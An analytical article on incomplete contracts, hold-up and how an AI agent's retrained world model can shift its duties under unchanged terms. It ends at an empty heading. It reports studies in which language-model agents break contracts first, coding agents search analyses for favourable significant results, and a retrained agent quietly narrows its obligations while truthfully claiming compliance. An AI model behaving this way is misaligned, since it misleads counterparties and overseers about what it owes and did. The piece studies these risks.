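# Opportunistic reinterpretation of agreed terms after an agent retrains its world model

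## Incomplete contracts, hold-up and agents that learn what words mean

Opportunistic reinterpretation occurs when one party to an agreement later comes to understand its terms differently, in its own favour, although the wording hasn't changed. People and firms have always been able to do this. AI agents that negotiate and act for a person or company raise a particular version of the problem, because an agent's understanding of a word comes from a trained model that its operator can retrain or replace at any time.

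Suppose a company leases compressors to a chemical plant. The company's agent monitors the sensor data and promises the plant's agent to report every "material anomaly". For each report, the company must also send a technician at its own expense. The plant then dismisses its inspection crew and schedules maintenance around the reports. Six months later, the company retrains its agent's model on newer data, and the reports fall from thirty a month to twelve, though neither the compressors' condition nor the contract has changed. The company now sends fewer technicians for the same rent, and the plant, its counterparty, must either pay for inspections again or risk a breakdown.

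The example is invented, and no published study seems to have measured the whole sequence between two autonomous agents. But economists have studied its parts for decades, mostly as problems of incomplete contracts and hold-up.

### Why agreements stay incomplete

An incomplete contract does not settle what each party owes in every possible situation. Some contracts only look complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably did not mean to require delivery after a hurricane had wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

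Contracts are left incomplete partly because drafting them costs money. *AI and the law* (2024) gives the example of a used-van buyer, who can hire an attorney to cover the many things that may go wrong. This saves money on later disputes, but each further clause costs more to write and prevents less trouble, so the buyer stops well short of a complete contract. Billion-dollar contracts are also full of phrases like "best efforts" and "good faith", although drafting costs alone might suggest that the parties to such large deals would keep drafting for much longer.

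Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) offer a reason in *Contractibility Design*. In their model, a principal (the party who offers the contract) wants to be able to prove a breach if an agent (the party who performs) departs from a promised action. Actions vary continuously, like the quality of a job. The principal therefore chooses an evidence structure, which determines which actions an arbitrator will be able to tell apart, and pays for every distinction. These payments include front-end costs for foreseeing cases and drafting language before the agent acts, and back-end costs for gathering proof afterwards.

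With front-end costs alone, every optimal evidence structure sorts the continuum of actions into finitely many classes, and within a class the agent may do as it likes. This holds however small the costs are. To see why, take a stretch of actions that the contract lumps together and split it in the middle, leaving a length t on either side. The drafter has to distinguish every action in the upper part from every action in the lower part, so the cost grows with t². The gain grows only with t³, because the contract was already close to right. Write the cost as c·t² and the gain as a·t³, and the split pays only while t is larger than c/a. A smaller c brings that limit nearer to zero but never to zero. Corrao and colleagues also derive a ceiling on the number N of classes:

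N ≤ 6 + ⌊3·x̄·J²·f / (g·K)⌋

Here x̄ is the largest possible action, f the highest density of agent types, and g the lowest front-end cost of telling two actions apart. J is the greatest curvature, in the action, of the surplus that the contract generates, and K is the least amount by which a more capable agent raises the surplus from doing more. The slope of the surplus, which measures how much money is at stake, does not appear, so a huge contract can be as vague as a trivial one.

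If AI made contracts easier to draft, g would fall and the ceiling would rise. Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, argues that language models should push parties towards more complete contracts for this reason, but doubts that the effect will go very far, because computation has limits too and data logs or model weights may not satisfy a court's standard of proof. Under the theorem, the classes would become finer, but there would still be finitely many.

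By contrast, Corrao and colleagues find that back-end costs (the costs of proof) alone, even large ones, leave the optimal contract complete. But their result concerns facts that someone can prove at a cost. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list facts that no court can verify, which they call non-contractible, among the reasons for incompleteness, along with situations that nobody foresaw. They also list gaps that parties leave on purpose. The parties may plan to renegotiate once they know more, or one of them may keep quiet about a missing case because raising it would reveal private information. A company that expects to retrain its agent next spring has an obvious motive to keep quiet in this way about the word "material".

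### Sunk investments and hold-up

A vague term does little harm to a party who can walk away. If the chemical plant could hire an equally good monitor tomorrow at the same price, fewer reports would inconvenience it for only a day. But the plant is tied to its supplier by relationship-specific investment, which is spending that is worth much less outside the relationship. It has disbanded its crew and built its maintenance system around one supplier's reports.

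Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give a numerical example of this exposure. A printer installs a press for a publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and its purchase price works out to another $4,000 a day, so the printer just breaks even. The best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut the payment to just above $3,500 and the printer will still do better by staying. The $2,000 difference is the appropriable quasi-rent, the most a party can lose after sinking its investment before it does better by leaving. Without the second publisher, the exposure would be $3,000, because the printer's only alternative would be to move the press elsewhere for the equivalent of $1,000 a day.

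Hold-up means exploiting a partner's sunk investment, and the gaps or flaws in a contract, to take a larger share than the parties agreed. Either party can do it. Klein and colleagues point out that the printer could extract more money from a publisher who has no other press at hand by alleging breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs, and that such conduct is hard to prove and therefore to litigate. Parties who fear a hold-up also invest less in the relationship, or pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise want.

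In the economist Oliver Williamson's theory of economic organisation, a hold-up requires bad faith. The theory centres on opportunism, which he defined as "self-interest seeking with guile". Williamson (1993) argued in *Opportunism and its Critics* that without opportunism, gaps in contracts would be harmless, because the parties would promise at the outset to disclose information candidly and cooperate when surprises came, and would keep that promise. He counted it as opportunistic to keep to the letter of an agreement while violating its spirit, and that description fairly fits a convenient new understanding of "material".

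Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, thinks the talk of guile is misleading. A hold-up can occur without deception when the contract fails to cover some unexpected change and the stronger party's concern for its reputation is too weak to stop it from profiting. *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist* goes further, arguing that contracts often fail for reasons unrelated to opportunism. Klein's account is more useful for retrained agents because it does not depend on finding an intention to deceive inside a model. But since contracts can also fail for other reasons, a drop in reports is not by itself evidence of opportunism.

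### General Motors and Fisher Body

The standard example of hold-up comes from the car industry, though the account is disputed. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy substantially all its car bodies from Fisher Body at cost plus 17.6 percent, and took 60 percent of Fisher's shares without gaining control. It bought the remaining shares in 1926. Klein and colleagues argue that the exclusive contract protected Fisher's investment but left General Motors exposed to hold-up. In their account, demand for closed cars rose sharply, the price formula became too generous to Fisher, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. By 1924, they say, General Motors found the arrangement intolerable.

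Coase (2000) reexamined the record in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* and found no evidence of a hold-up; the plants had not been far away. Hansen (2018) recounts that Klein eventually replaced the hold-up he had first described with another. In the newer account, General Motors asked in 1922 for smaller body plants beside its assembly plants, a request the contract did not cover, and Fisher agreed only after General Motors promised to pay for half of the new investment. The price formula stayed the same, so the 17.6 percent meant to reward Fisher for its own capital now also gave it a return on capital that General Motors had put up.

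Brooks, in the sceptical review *The holdup game*, is not persuaded by Klein's account either. Fisher had other customers to consider and good reasons to want compensation for moving. General Motors could order bodies elsewhere if Fisher missed its schedules. Most importantly, Klein assumes that Fisher was obliged to finance the new plants, but the contract had no express term on who should. *Fisher Body revisited* (Roider, 2006) gives Klein some support, with a formal model that fits his view that the rise in demand for closed bodies was pivotal. Overall, the 1978 version of the hold-up story is no longer tenable, and the later versions depend on interpretation.

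Brooks's last objection is the relevant one here. To say that a party took more than its share, one must first establish what the contract gave it, and in 1922 the contract left that open. The chemical plant has the same problem. It can complain that eighteen reports a month are missing only if it can show that the agreement required the old practice rather than the new one.

### The same words after an update

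In Klein's account of 1922, the facts changed around a fixed formula, whereas in the compressor case the facts stay fixed and the supplier's world model changes. An agent's world model is the set of learned concepts and predictions it uses to describe and classify situations. An update is any retraining or replacement of that model after the parties have made their agreement. Updates matter to the contract because the model determines the agent's reading, which is the rule that turns a term and a situation into a duty. The reading can be written as r(w, s; M), where w is the term, s is the situation and M is the current model, and its value is a duty such as "report" or "do nothing". The agreement fixes w, the world determines s, and an update replaces M with M′. Wherever r(w, s; M′) differs from r(w, s; M), the duty has changed without an edit to the text.

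The change may come from the concept, if the new model defines "anomaly" more narrowly. It may come from the description of events, if the new model groups three pressure spikes in one night into a single incident. Or it may come from a forecast, in which case even a carefully drafted definition with a dollar threshold gives little protection. Suppose the parties had defined "material" as an expected loss above $10,000. The old model puts the chance that a certain vibration ends in a $1 million breakdown at 2 percent, so the expected loss is $20,000 and the agent reports the vibration. The new model puts the chance at 0.5 percent, so the expected loss is $5,000 and the agent does not report it.

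In the model of Corrao and colleagues, the classes stay fixed once the principal has designed them, and the arbitrator applies the same boundaries that the parties contracted on. Their result explains why broad terms like "material anomaly" will survive even among agents that can draft contracts with almost no effort. One side could plausibly move the boundaries within such a term later, but they did not model this.

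The number of reports may also have fallen because the reports became more accurate. If eighteen of the original thirty were false alarms, a conscientious engineer would have dropped them too. An honest refinement is an update that evidence and accuracy explain, and that the company would have made even if each report earned it money instead of requiring it to pay for a technician's visit. A self-serving update is one whose effect on the terms is due at least partly to the updating agent's gain, whether or not the agent or its operator intended this. This definition follows Klein rather than Williamson in not requiring guile.

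### A designer's contract with a machine

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied the economics of incomplete contracts to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. They compare contracts to reward functions, the formulas designers use to score a system's behaviour, because both leave things out. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the omissions have similar causes. Designers, like contract drafters, cannot think of everything, and engineering effort, like drafting, costs money. They also compare facts that no court can verify to learning problems that no known technique solves. They conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward, as economists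 look for the best incomplete contract.

Some of the lessons they draw are technical. Strong rewards for what is easy to measure can crowd out what is hard to measure, so a self-driving car may need a weaker incentive for speed to drive considerately. They also discuss hold-up as a risk when someone wants to revise an arrangement. The old contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the new one, so a sufficiently strategic AI might have to be "bought out" of its first reward function.

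Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw their main lesson from law. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase that appears in its path. A person working on the same terms walks around it, because courts and customs add implied terms to human contracts, and people have learned to anticipate them. They infer that AI systems will need a similar ability to predict what a community would count as wrongful.

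All this concerns a designer and the designer's own machine. The two share a goal in principle, although they conflict once the stated reward departs from what the designer wanted, and the designer can in theory override the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say they do not picture machines and designers bargaining over rewards as people bargain over terms. The leasing company's agent and the plant's agent, however, do bargain and serve different owners from the start, and the plant has no authority to correct the leasing agent's model.

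The legal half of the argument applies better here, and it shows where the plant is weakest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people are willing to sign incomplete contracts because both sides expect a neutral process to fill the gaps, with results they can roughly predict. They leave open whether robots will need specialised legal institutions to resolve ambiguity. Until the plant takes its complaint to a neutral outside body, the leasing company's agent alone decides what "material" means, using a model that the leasing company trains.

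## How an update can transfer value from one party to the other

The leasing company's power over the plant depends on the order of events. The two sign while the plant can still choose another supplier. The plant then makes an investment it cannot recover, after which the company updates its agent's model and the agent performs the contract under the new reading. The plant must now accept the reduced service, bargain to restore the old service, or leave. If the update had come before the plant dismissed its inspection crew, it would have lost very little by leaving.

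Replacing model M with M′ removes some of the company's duties, but it can also add to the plant's, in which case one party's model determines the duties of both. Suppose the contract requires the plant to give the monitoring agent "adequate access", which under M meant a feed from the sensors. Under M′ it also means live data from the plant's control system, and the agent withholds its reports until it gets that data.

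*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) describes a simulated supply business in which language-model agents negotiate contracts and carry them out. The paper treats each contract as a test C(τ), which equals 1 if a whole course of events τ complied with the contract and 0 if it did not. A separate language model translates the contract's wording into this test, and the researchers judge both parties against it from start to finish. For the plant and its supplier, the test would also have to include the model version, as C(τ; M), because the same month with twelve reports can fail under M and pass under M′.

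### A worked example

Suppose the leasing company is A and the plant is B, with all amounts in thousands of dollars over the life of the contract. B pays A 50 for monitoring that is worth 100 to B and costs A 30 to provide. B also spends 40 on integrating its own systems with A's reports. If B leaves later, it can reuse 10 worth of that equipment elsewhere. Without a deal, both get nothing. For simplicity, access under the old reading costs B nothing and brings A nothing.

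| | Old reading (M) | New reading (M′) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of monitoring to B | 100 | 70 |
| Price B pays A | 50 | 50 |
| Cost to B of giving access | 0 | 8 |
| B's gain from staying | 50 | 12 |
| Integration, already spent | 40 | 40 |
| B's final result | 10 | −28 |
| A's cost of monitoring | 30 | 15 |
| Value of access to A | 0 | 6 |
| A's final result | 20 | 41 |
| Joint gain | 30 | 13 |

B would have done better never to sign, but it can't recover the 40 by leaving. It stays because staying yields 12 and leaving yields 10.

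Before the update, B's appropriable quasi-rent was 40, the difference between its gain of 50 from staying and its fallback of 10. B loses 38 of that through the update. A gains only 21, and the remaining 17 is wasted. The narrower reporting duty accounts for 15 of the waste, because B loses 30 from it and A gains 15. The wider access accounts for the other 2, because B loses 8 and A gains 6.

Because the new reading wastes value, both parties can gain by bargaining. B would pay up to 38 to restore the old reading, and A would want at least 21. If they split the difference, B pays 29.5 and ends at −19.5, while A ends at 49.5. This restores the full joint gain of 30, but A ends up with more than if B had accepted the new reading. A could therefore profit from adopting a reading it never means to keep. However, B will pay only if A can promise not to retrain the model again next month, and the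 original contract included no such promise.

### Why a lower price does not help

Suppose B sees the danger before signing and asks for a discount, from 50 to 35. Under the new reading in the table, B would then gain 27 from staying, which is still 17 more than its fallback. That margin lets A narrow "material" further or widen "access" again. As long as each step saves A something and nobody stops it, A can continue until B is almost indifferent between staying and leaving. B then ends at 10 − 40 = −30, as it would at a price of 50 or 20, because the discount only lets A stretch the reading further before B leaves.

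If B expects this, it will refuse the deal or demand protection, such as a payment, when it signs. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) describes a standard solution in which a seller who will later have the upper hand pays the buyer at the outset "for the privilege of being able to hold B up". Here, A would have to pay B at least 30, and only after the integration was finished, because otherwise B could take the money and build nothing. Fisher Body got something similar in 1922, when General Motors promised to fund half of the new plants.

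Such a payment makes B willing to sign, but it doesn't recover the waste. A would finish with at most 13, which is the 41 from the table plus at most 2 from pushing B to its limit, minus the 30. If A could bind itself to the old reading, it would have 20. The supplier therefore loses by being free to reinterpret when customers foresee the problem, and customers bear the loss when they don't.

Language-model agents seem to anticipate this kind of problem, at least when the rules are spelled out. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play a one-round hold-up game. A seller could spend $8,000 adapting a unit to one buyer's needs, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. In one version, the buyer could buy only by exercising an option to purchase at $15,000, and all 288 sellers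 adapted the unit. In another version, the buyer could let the option lapse and make its own take-it-or-leave-it offer, and none of the 288 sellers adapted it.

People may be more trusting than the agents, or just more hopeful. In the earlier laboratory experiment that Yao and colleagues adapted, sellers invested in 67.2 percent of pairs under the option that the buyer could bypass, compared with 41.5 percent without any contract. The agents' games don't measure reinterpretation, because no agent's model changed and no term was vague. They do suggest that an agent will decline to invest if it knows its partner can get around the contract, so the gains from the deal are lost before any update takes place.

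### The self-enforcing range

Most firms that could exploit a dependent partner usually don't. Benjamin Klein offered an explanation in a 1996 article, which *That Great Klein (1996) Paper* (Peter Klein, 2009) quotes at length. Courts enforce the written terms of a contract, but the parties enforce the unwritten ones themselves, since a firm that holds up its partner risks its reputation and the partner's retaliation. The self-enforcing range is the set of circumstances in which these losses outweigh the gain from a hold-up. Parties know when they sign that events may carry them outside this range, and they accept that risk because they expect the trade to be worth it.

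Hart (2009), in *Hold-Up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points*, turned the range into a formula. In this model, a hold-up is an open demand: one party threatens to stop cooperating unless the other agrees to a better price. The two renegotiate, but relations have soured, and they lose a fraction λ of the gains from trade because neither will do the small favours that no contract can require. They divide equally whatever is left above their fallbacks. Let v be the buyer's value, c the seller's cost, and r_B and r_A the fallbacks of buyer and seller. The amount to divide is

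G = (1 − λ)(v − c) − r_A − r_B

and neither party starts a hold-up while the contract price lies between

p_L = c + r_A + G/2 and p_H = v − r_B − G/2.

In the worked example, v is 100, c is 30, r_B is 10 and r_A is 0. If bad relations would destroy 40 percent of the gains, then G is 32 and the range runs from 46 to 74, which includes the price of 50. A makes no open demand because it would get only 16 that way, compared with 20 by honouring the contract. If technicians' wages then rise until A's cost is 60, the range moves to between 67 and 83. The old price is now below the range, and A holds B up.

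But even before wages rise, A can get 41 by retraining its agent and saying nothing. A price inside the range deters A from making demands, though it does not deter it from reading the terms more narrowly, at least until B notices and relations worsen.

Good field evidence shows that surprises of the kind Benjamin Klein described lead firms to break contracts. In *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, Blouin and Macchiavello compared the market price of coffee at delivery with the price implied by futures markets when the parties signed. Unexpected rises increased defaults on fixed-price contracts but not on contracts whose price followed the market. They estimate that roughly half of the observed defaults were strategic. However, these defaults were open failures to deliver, and a supplier would find it hard to reinterpret a term as clear as "coffee".

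AI agents also break agreements openly. Sajja and Zimmermann told agents to maximise their own results and paired them with programmed partners that kept to the contract as long as the agents did. Depending on the model and its role, the agents broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, and it typically withheld the last payment once all the goods had arrived. Telling agents not to breach first, or giving them institutional reasons to comply such as future dealings with the same partner, lowered the rates to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. This fits the idea that future business keeps parties inside the range. It also suggests that the range may be rather narrow for an agent told only to maximise profit.

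### What a party does when it feels cheated

Hart took the idea of soured relations from his earlier paper with Moore. Hart and Moore distinguish performance within the letter of a contract, which courts can enforce, from performance within its spirit, which they cannot. For example, a judge can establish that a wedding caterer served food, but not how good the cake was. In their theory, people willingly provide the extra quality and help if they get what they believe the contract entitles them to. If the contract permits several outcomes, each side tends to feel entitled to the one that suits it best. A party that gets less than it feels entitled to "shades", meaning it holds back on the parts of its performance that courts cannot enforce.

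In their model, shading reduces the other party's payoff by θ times the shortfall, where θ lies between 0 and 1. If B feels entitled to the old reading, its shortfall is 38. If θ is 0.5, B answers data requests late, disputes invoices and gives A a bad reference until A has lost 19. A then keeps only 2 of the 21 it gained from the update, and the joint gain drops from 13 to −6. When θ is above about 0.55, A loses more from shading than it gained from the update.

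Hart and Moore also argue that the parties cannot bargain the loss away. A concession that makes B less resentful makes A more resentful, because A now feels entitled to its own reading. Hart and Moore think the parties should settle the point when they sign, while competition among suppliers still gives them an outside measure of what is fair. Hart, Fehr and Zehnder tested the theory in the laboratory in *Contracts as Reference Points – Experimental Evidence* (2011). Flexible contracts led to significant shading and rigid ones to much less, and people mostly shaded over outcomes that the contract allowed. A contract that promises every "material anomaly" arguably allows an outcome of twelve reports a month.

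An AI agent in B's position may well not retaliate like this. Yao and colleagues tested 768 seller agents that had already paid for the adaptation, offering each at most half of what it had spent. All 768 accepted. An Opus seller reasoned that the money was gone, that accepting left it slightly better off, and that refusing would bring no future leverage in a one-time deal.

The same logic would keep B in the monitoring contract. If B left, it would lose 2 and A would lose 41. An angry plant manager might well accept that loss to hurt A, and A would have to take the possibility seriously. An agent that always picks the higher payoff can't credibly threaten to leave, and A can rely on that.

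Still, the sellers in that experiment could only accept or reject, whereas a party can shade by small degrees and with little loss to itself. The closest thing to shading was refusing an offer of zero, which cost the seller nothing. In games where the researchers asked for no written reason, Opus sellers refused such offers in 21 of 65 cases when a bypassed option had named a price, and in 2 of 96 cases without a contract. GPT-6.1 Sol accepted every one. The difference among Opus sellers may be a faint trace of the human pattern.

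### A hold-up without a demand

Hart counts the exploitation of ambiguous terms among the ordinary forms of opportunism, so economists would recognise what A has done. In the formal model, however, a hold-up begins with a demand, which provokes the victim. When A updates, it doesn't demand renegotiation, the wording stays the same, and the invoices look the same as before.

This makes B much less likely to retaliate. When the partners in Sajja and Zimmermann's games broke the contract at once, the agents responded in kind in 89.5 to 100 percent of the relevant games. But those partners had simply failed to pay or deliver. Eighteen missing reports, by contrast, may look like a quiet month, and B may not connect them with a retraining that A never mentioned. If A would lose 30 from retaliation but B has only an even chance of noticing, A's expected loss is 15, which is less than the 21 it stands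 to gain.

A's agent may also hold the new reading sincerely. Hart and Moore allow that a human seller may come to believe that their own skill created most of the value, and so feel that they deserve a higher price. A firm's staff may at least remember how they used to read the contract, but a retrained agent may retain nothing of M. If B asks whether it has reported every material anomaly, it will answer yes, which is true by the standard of M′, so B could question it at length without catching it in a lie.

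Shared norms normally limit how much two readings of the same terms can differ. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask how developers could build agents that are competent in such norms. Even if both agents had this competence when they signed, a later update could change it in one of them.

### When the problem disappears

The most that A can take is B's gain from staying minus its fallback, or 50 − f in the example, which is 40 when the fallback is 10. If B could reuse all its equipment with an equally good supplier, f would be 50 and A could take nothing. With a fallback of 35, A could take up to 15, but the update in the table would take more than that, driving B away and costing A its original profit of 20.

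A poor fallback usually results from a large sunk investment, but B can be trapped without having made one. Hart and Moore's wedding caterer is easy to replace six months ahead and very hard to replace in the final week, although neither side has made any special investment. B's vulnerability depends on how much it would lose by leaving on the day the update takes effect. Hart adds that a fallback protects a buyer best when its value rises with the value of the deal. A plant that kept a few inspectors would have this protection, since they would be most useful in the months when A's reports mattered most.

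A neutral interpreter would also remove the problem if it applied a reading that A could not change. A could then retrain as often as it liked and would still owe what it owed under M. But the interpreter has to be able to recognise good performance. *Opportunism and Incomplete Contracts* (Casas-Arce and Kittsteiner, 2010) gives an example in which a court can't. A seller can develop a version of a product that is cheaper to make and just as good. A fixed price lets the seller keep the savings, which gives it an incentive to develop one. But it can also develop a useless version that is cheaper still and that no court can tell from the real improvement. It then threatens to deliver the useless version, and the buyer has to pay it to supply the ordinary product instead.

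The buyer in this example can tell the sham from the real improvement, but this doesn't help because only the court's view counts. If the sham costs less to develop than the real improvement, no contract can induce the seller to develop the real one, and the parties do best to leave the matter open and negotiate later. The fixed monitoring fee has the same weakness, because it rewards A equally for a model that finds real faults at lower cost and for one that reports fewer of them.

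Equal power to update does not by itself protect the parties. Suppose B can also retrain its agent and impose a mirror-image reading on A, so that B gains 21 and A loses 38. If both do this, B ends at −7 and A at 3. The transfers cancel out, but each party is 17 worse off than under the old readings. Each gains 21 by updating whatever the other does, so both will update unless they can see and answer each other's changes and expect to keep dealing with each other.

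In practice the power is rarely equal. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies to AI agents an older economic argument that control over whatever a contract leaves open improves a party's position in later bargaining, and so affects how much it is willing to invest beforehand. This effect can be strong. In games that Yao and colleagues ran, all 192 sellers paid for the adaptation without any contract when the seller, instead of the buyer, named the final price. In the monitoring agreement, B invests, but A controls the model that determines what B gets in return.

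## Gaining by choosing which model to adopt and what to learn

In the worked example, the leasing company (A) gained 21 by replacing M with M′. A could obtain a favorable M′ by telling its engineers to build a model that overlooks faults, but the instruction would be incriminating and the model would probably fail ordinary accuracy tests. Two other methods are less conspicuous and don't require A or its agent to say anything false. A can train several respectable models and adopt the one under which it owes least, or it can choose which tests to run and which data to collect before its agent forms a view.

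### Equally accurate models that disagree

An agent can gain by choosing among models only if good models disagree about individual cases. They often do, which researchers call model multiplicity. The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to it in 2001 as the "Rashomon effect", named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Breiman was concerned that equally good models explain the same data differently. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) studied how such models can make different predictions about the same case.

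They give a small example with 100 cases, half of them positive, and four simple classification rules. Each rule gets 75 cases right, the most any rule of that type can. Yet any two of them disagree on 50 cases, and all four never agree on any case. Two of the rules label 75 cases positive and the other two label only 25. If every positive meant a report and a technician's visit, A could cut its visits by two-thirds without losing accuracy by switching from one of the first two rules to one of the others.

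Something similar can happen with real data. Marx and colleagues examined records from COMPAS, a tool used in the United States to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They considered competing models up to 1 percent less accurate than the best one. The largest share of predictions that could change if one of these replaced the best model, called discrepancy, was over 17 percent. The share of people whose prediction would change under at least one of them, called ambiguity, was 44 percent. Discrepancy matters more for A because A has to adopt one model for all its cases.

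Models that agree on every yes-or-no question can still differ about probabilities. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes two models that classify everyone identically, though one puts a person's risk at 9.3 percent and the other puts it at 40 percent. Under the earlier $10,000 threshold for "material", A would have to report a possible $50,000 breakdown at a risk of 40 percent but not at 9.3 percent.

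A has many ways to produce such alternatives. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists how the problem is formulated, the features, the training data and the type of model as sources of equally good models. Even when a developer fixes all of these, noise in the data and the random numbers that start a training run can lead to different models. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) defines multiplicity generally as two models performing similarly on every chosen measure of performance but differing on some other measure. This definition suits contracts well, and for A the other measure is the total it owes.

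### The lowest of ten candidates

Suppose A trains n candidate models and calculates what it would owe under each. If these estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest is on average

m − a(n)·σ

where a(n) is 1.54 for ten candidates, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. If the candidates average thirty reports a month with a standard deviation of four, the lowest of ten will produce about 24 reports and the lowest of twenty about 22.5. No individual candidate has to be biased. Each might have been a perfectly fair choice had A trained it alone, and the bias comes from choosing after seeing the bill.

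The gain is smaller when candidates resemble each other, as models trained on the same sensor data will. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of ρ, the expected reduction is a(n)·σ·√(1−ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves the reduction, so the best of ten candidates saves A only three reports a month.

Drawing candidates at random therefore can't easily explain a fall from thirty reports to twelve. Twelve is 4.5 standard deviations below the mean, and A would need more than 100,000 independent candidates to expect one that low. But A doesn't have to draw at random. Marx and colleagues used an optimisation program to search directly for the near-best model whose predictions differ most from the current model's. A could use a similar program to minimise reports while keeping accuracy at or above a set minimum.

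Such a search can work well when the goal is benign. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a system that prisons in Catalonia use to assess the risk of reoffending. They searched models of nearly equal accuracy for those whose error rates differed least between groups of prisoners. With a tolerance of 1 percent in the training objective, they cut the largest gap between groups to at most 5 percentage points on later data.

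They then tried giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of 78 such models. Compared with single models of the same type, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged as risky from 43 to 27.8 percent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31.1 percent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, rose only from 70 to 70.6 percent. Singh and Castillo favour this rule because an excessive score harms prisoners, who can rarely contest it. If A used the same rule, it would resolve every doubtful case in favour of the stronger party. A could present it as a careful system that reports an anomaly only when all its models agree, and the problem might well not show up in a check on balanced accuracy.

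### What AI agents find when they search

Language models make this kind of search easy, because a new candidate may need only a different model or a reworded prompt. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices can change a conclusion. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks taken from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared the results with those from human labels.

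When the human labels showed no significant difference between two groups of texts, at least one combination of model and prompt showed a significant difference in 94.4 percent of cases. When there was a real difference, some combination hid it in 98.1 percent of cases and some combination reversed it in 68.3 percent. Even with only the seven best models to choose from, false differences could be found in 69.7 percent of cases. These figures measure what a determined searcher could find, and an ordinary choice of model would go wrong much less often. But Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed. A phrase like "material anomaly" would probably give a searcher more room, since the disputed cases are the ones that matter.

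A might not have to do the searching itself. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave coding agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A sound test fixed in advance would report a significant result about 5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54 percent of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88 percent. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. So an operator who asks for a model that is "accurate and commercially sensible" may get a favourable selection without requesting one.

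Outside review catches some of this. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses with models from 2025 and had an AI auditor read the full record of each. The auditor rejected 57 percent of the runs in which the prompt openly encouraged searching for supporting results, compared with 23 percent under a neutral prompt. Among the analyses that passed, analysts given the most confirmation-seeking prompt still supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than those given the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset.

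### Colliard's model of banks

Banks faced a similar choice before AI agents did. International rules let many of them use their own risk models to calculate how much capital (shareholders' money) they must hold against their loans. A model that predicts fewer losses lets a bank lend more. A bank with $5 million of capital can lend $100 million if the requirement is 5 percent, and $125 million if it is 4 percent.

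Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, turned this into a formal model. A regulator first announces a capital requirement α for each risk model in a plausible range, with a higher requirement for models that predict more defaults. The bank privately learns that s is the correct model and then reports some model s′. Reporting a more optimistic model than s costs c(s′, s), and the cost rises with the distance between them, because the bank must persuade its supervisor and may make poor decisions along the way. In the version without penalties, the bank chooses s′ to maximise

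π(α(s′), s) − c(s′, s)

where π is its expected profit. It moves towards optimistic models until the profit from one more step no longer covers the cost.

The leasing company's choice can follow the same logic. Suppose each report it drops saves $500, and dropping x reports costs it 25x² dollars in extra breakdowns, poor planning and awkward questions. Its best choice is to drop ten. If technicians' visits become more expensive and each dropped report saves $750, it will drop fifteen. An honest modelling error would be the same size in both cases. Colliard uses this contrast to distinguish strategic model choice from honest error in banks. Four conditions should lead strategic banks to pick more optimistic models but have no effect on honest errors: thin capital, high demand for loans, weak supervision, and capital requirements that respond more strongly to the model.

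A minimum capital ratio works badly in Colliard's model because it forces the safest banks to lend less, which raises interest rates and gives riskier banks above the minimum more reason to choose optimistic models. Penalising a bank when its losses exceed its forecast works much better, provided the competing models make different predictions about ordinary losses. If their predictions differ only for rare disasters, the regulator learns which model was right after the bank has already failed and can't pay the penalty. The plant could face the same difficulty if two models make the same predictions about everyday vibrations but different ones about explosions.

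The published version, Colliard (2019), adds that a supervisor can deter the practice by auditing models. But a national supervisor may tolerate biased models if it prefers different capital ratios from those that international authorities set.

Colliard's bank misreports, since it knows the right model and submits another. A may not know which model is right. If it considers all ten candidates equally plausible, it can adopt the cheapest and truthfully call it one of the best available. The cost c may also be lower for A. A company that schedules its own repairs with the same model will suffer if the model overlooks faults, but it can avoid this by keeping a more accurate model for internal use.

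### Choosing what to learn

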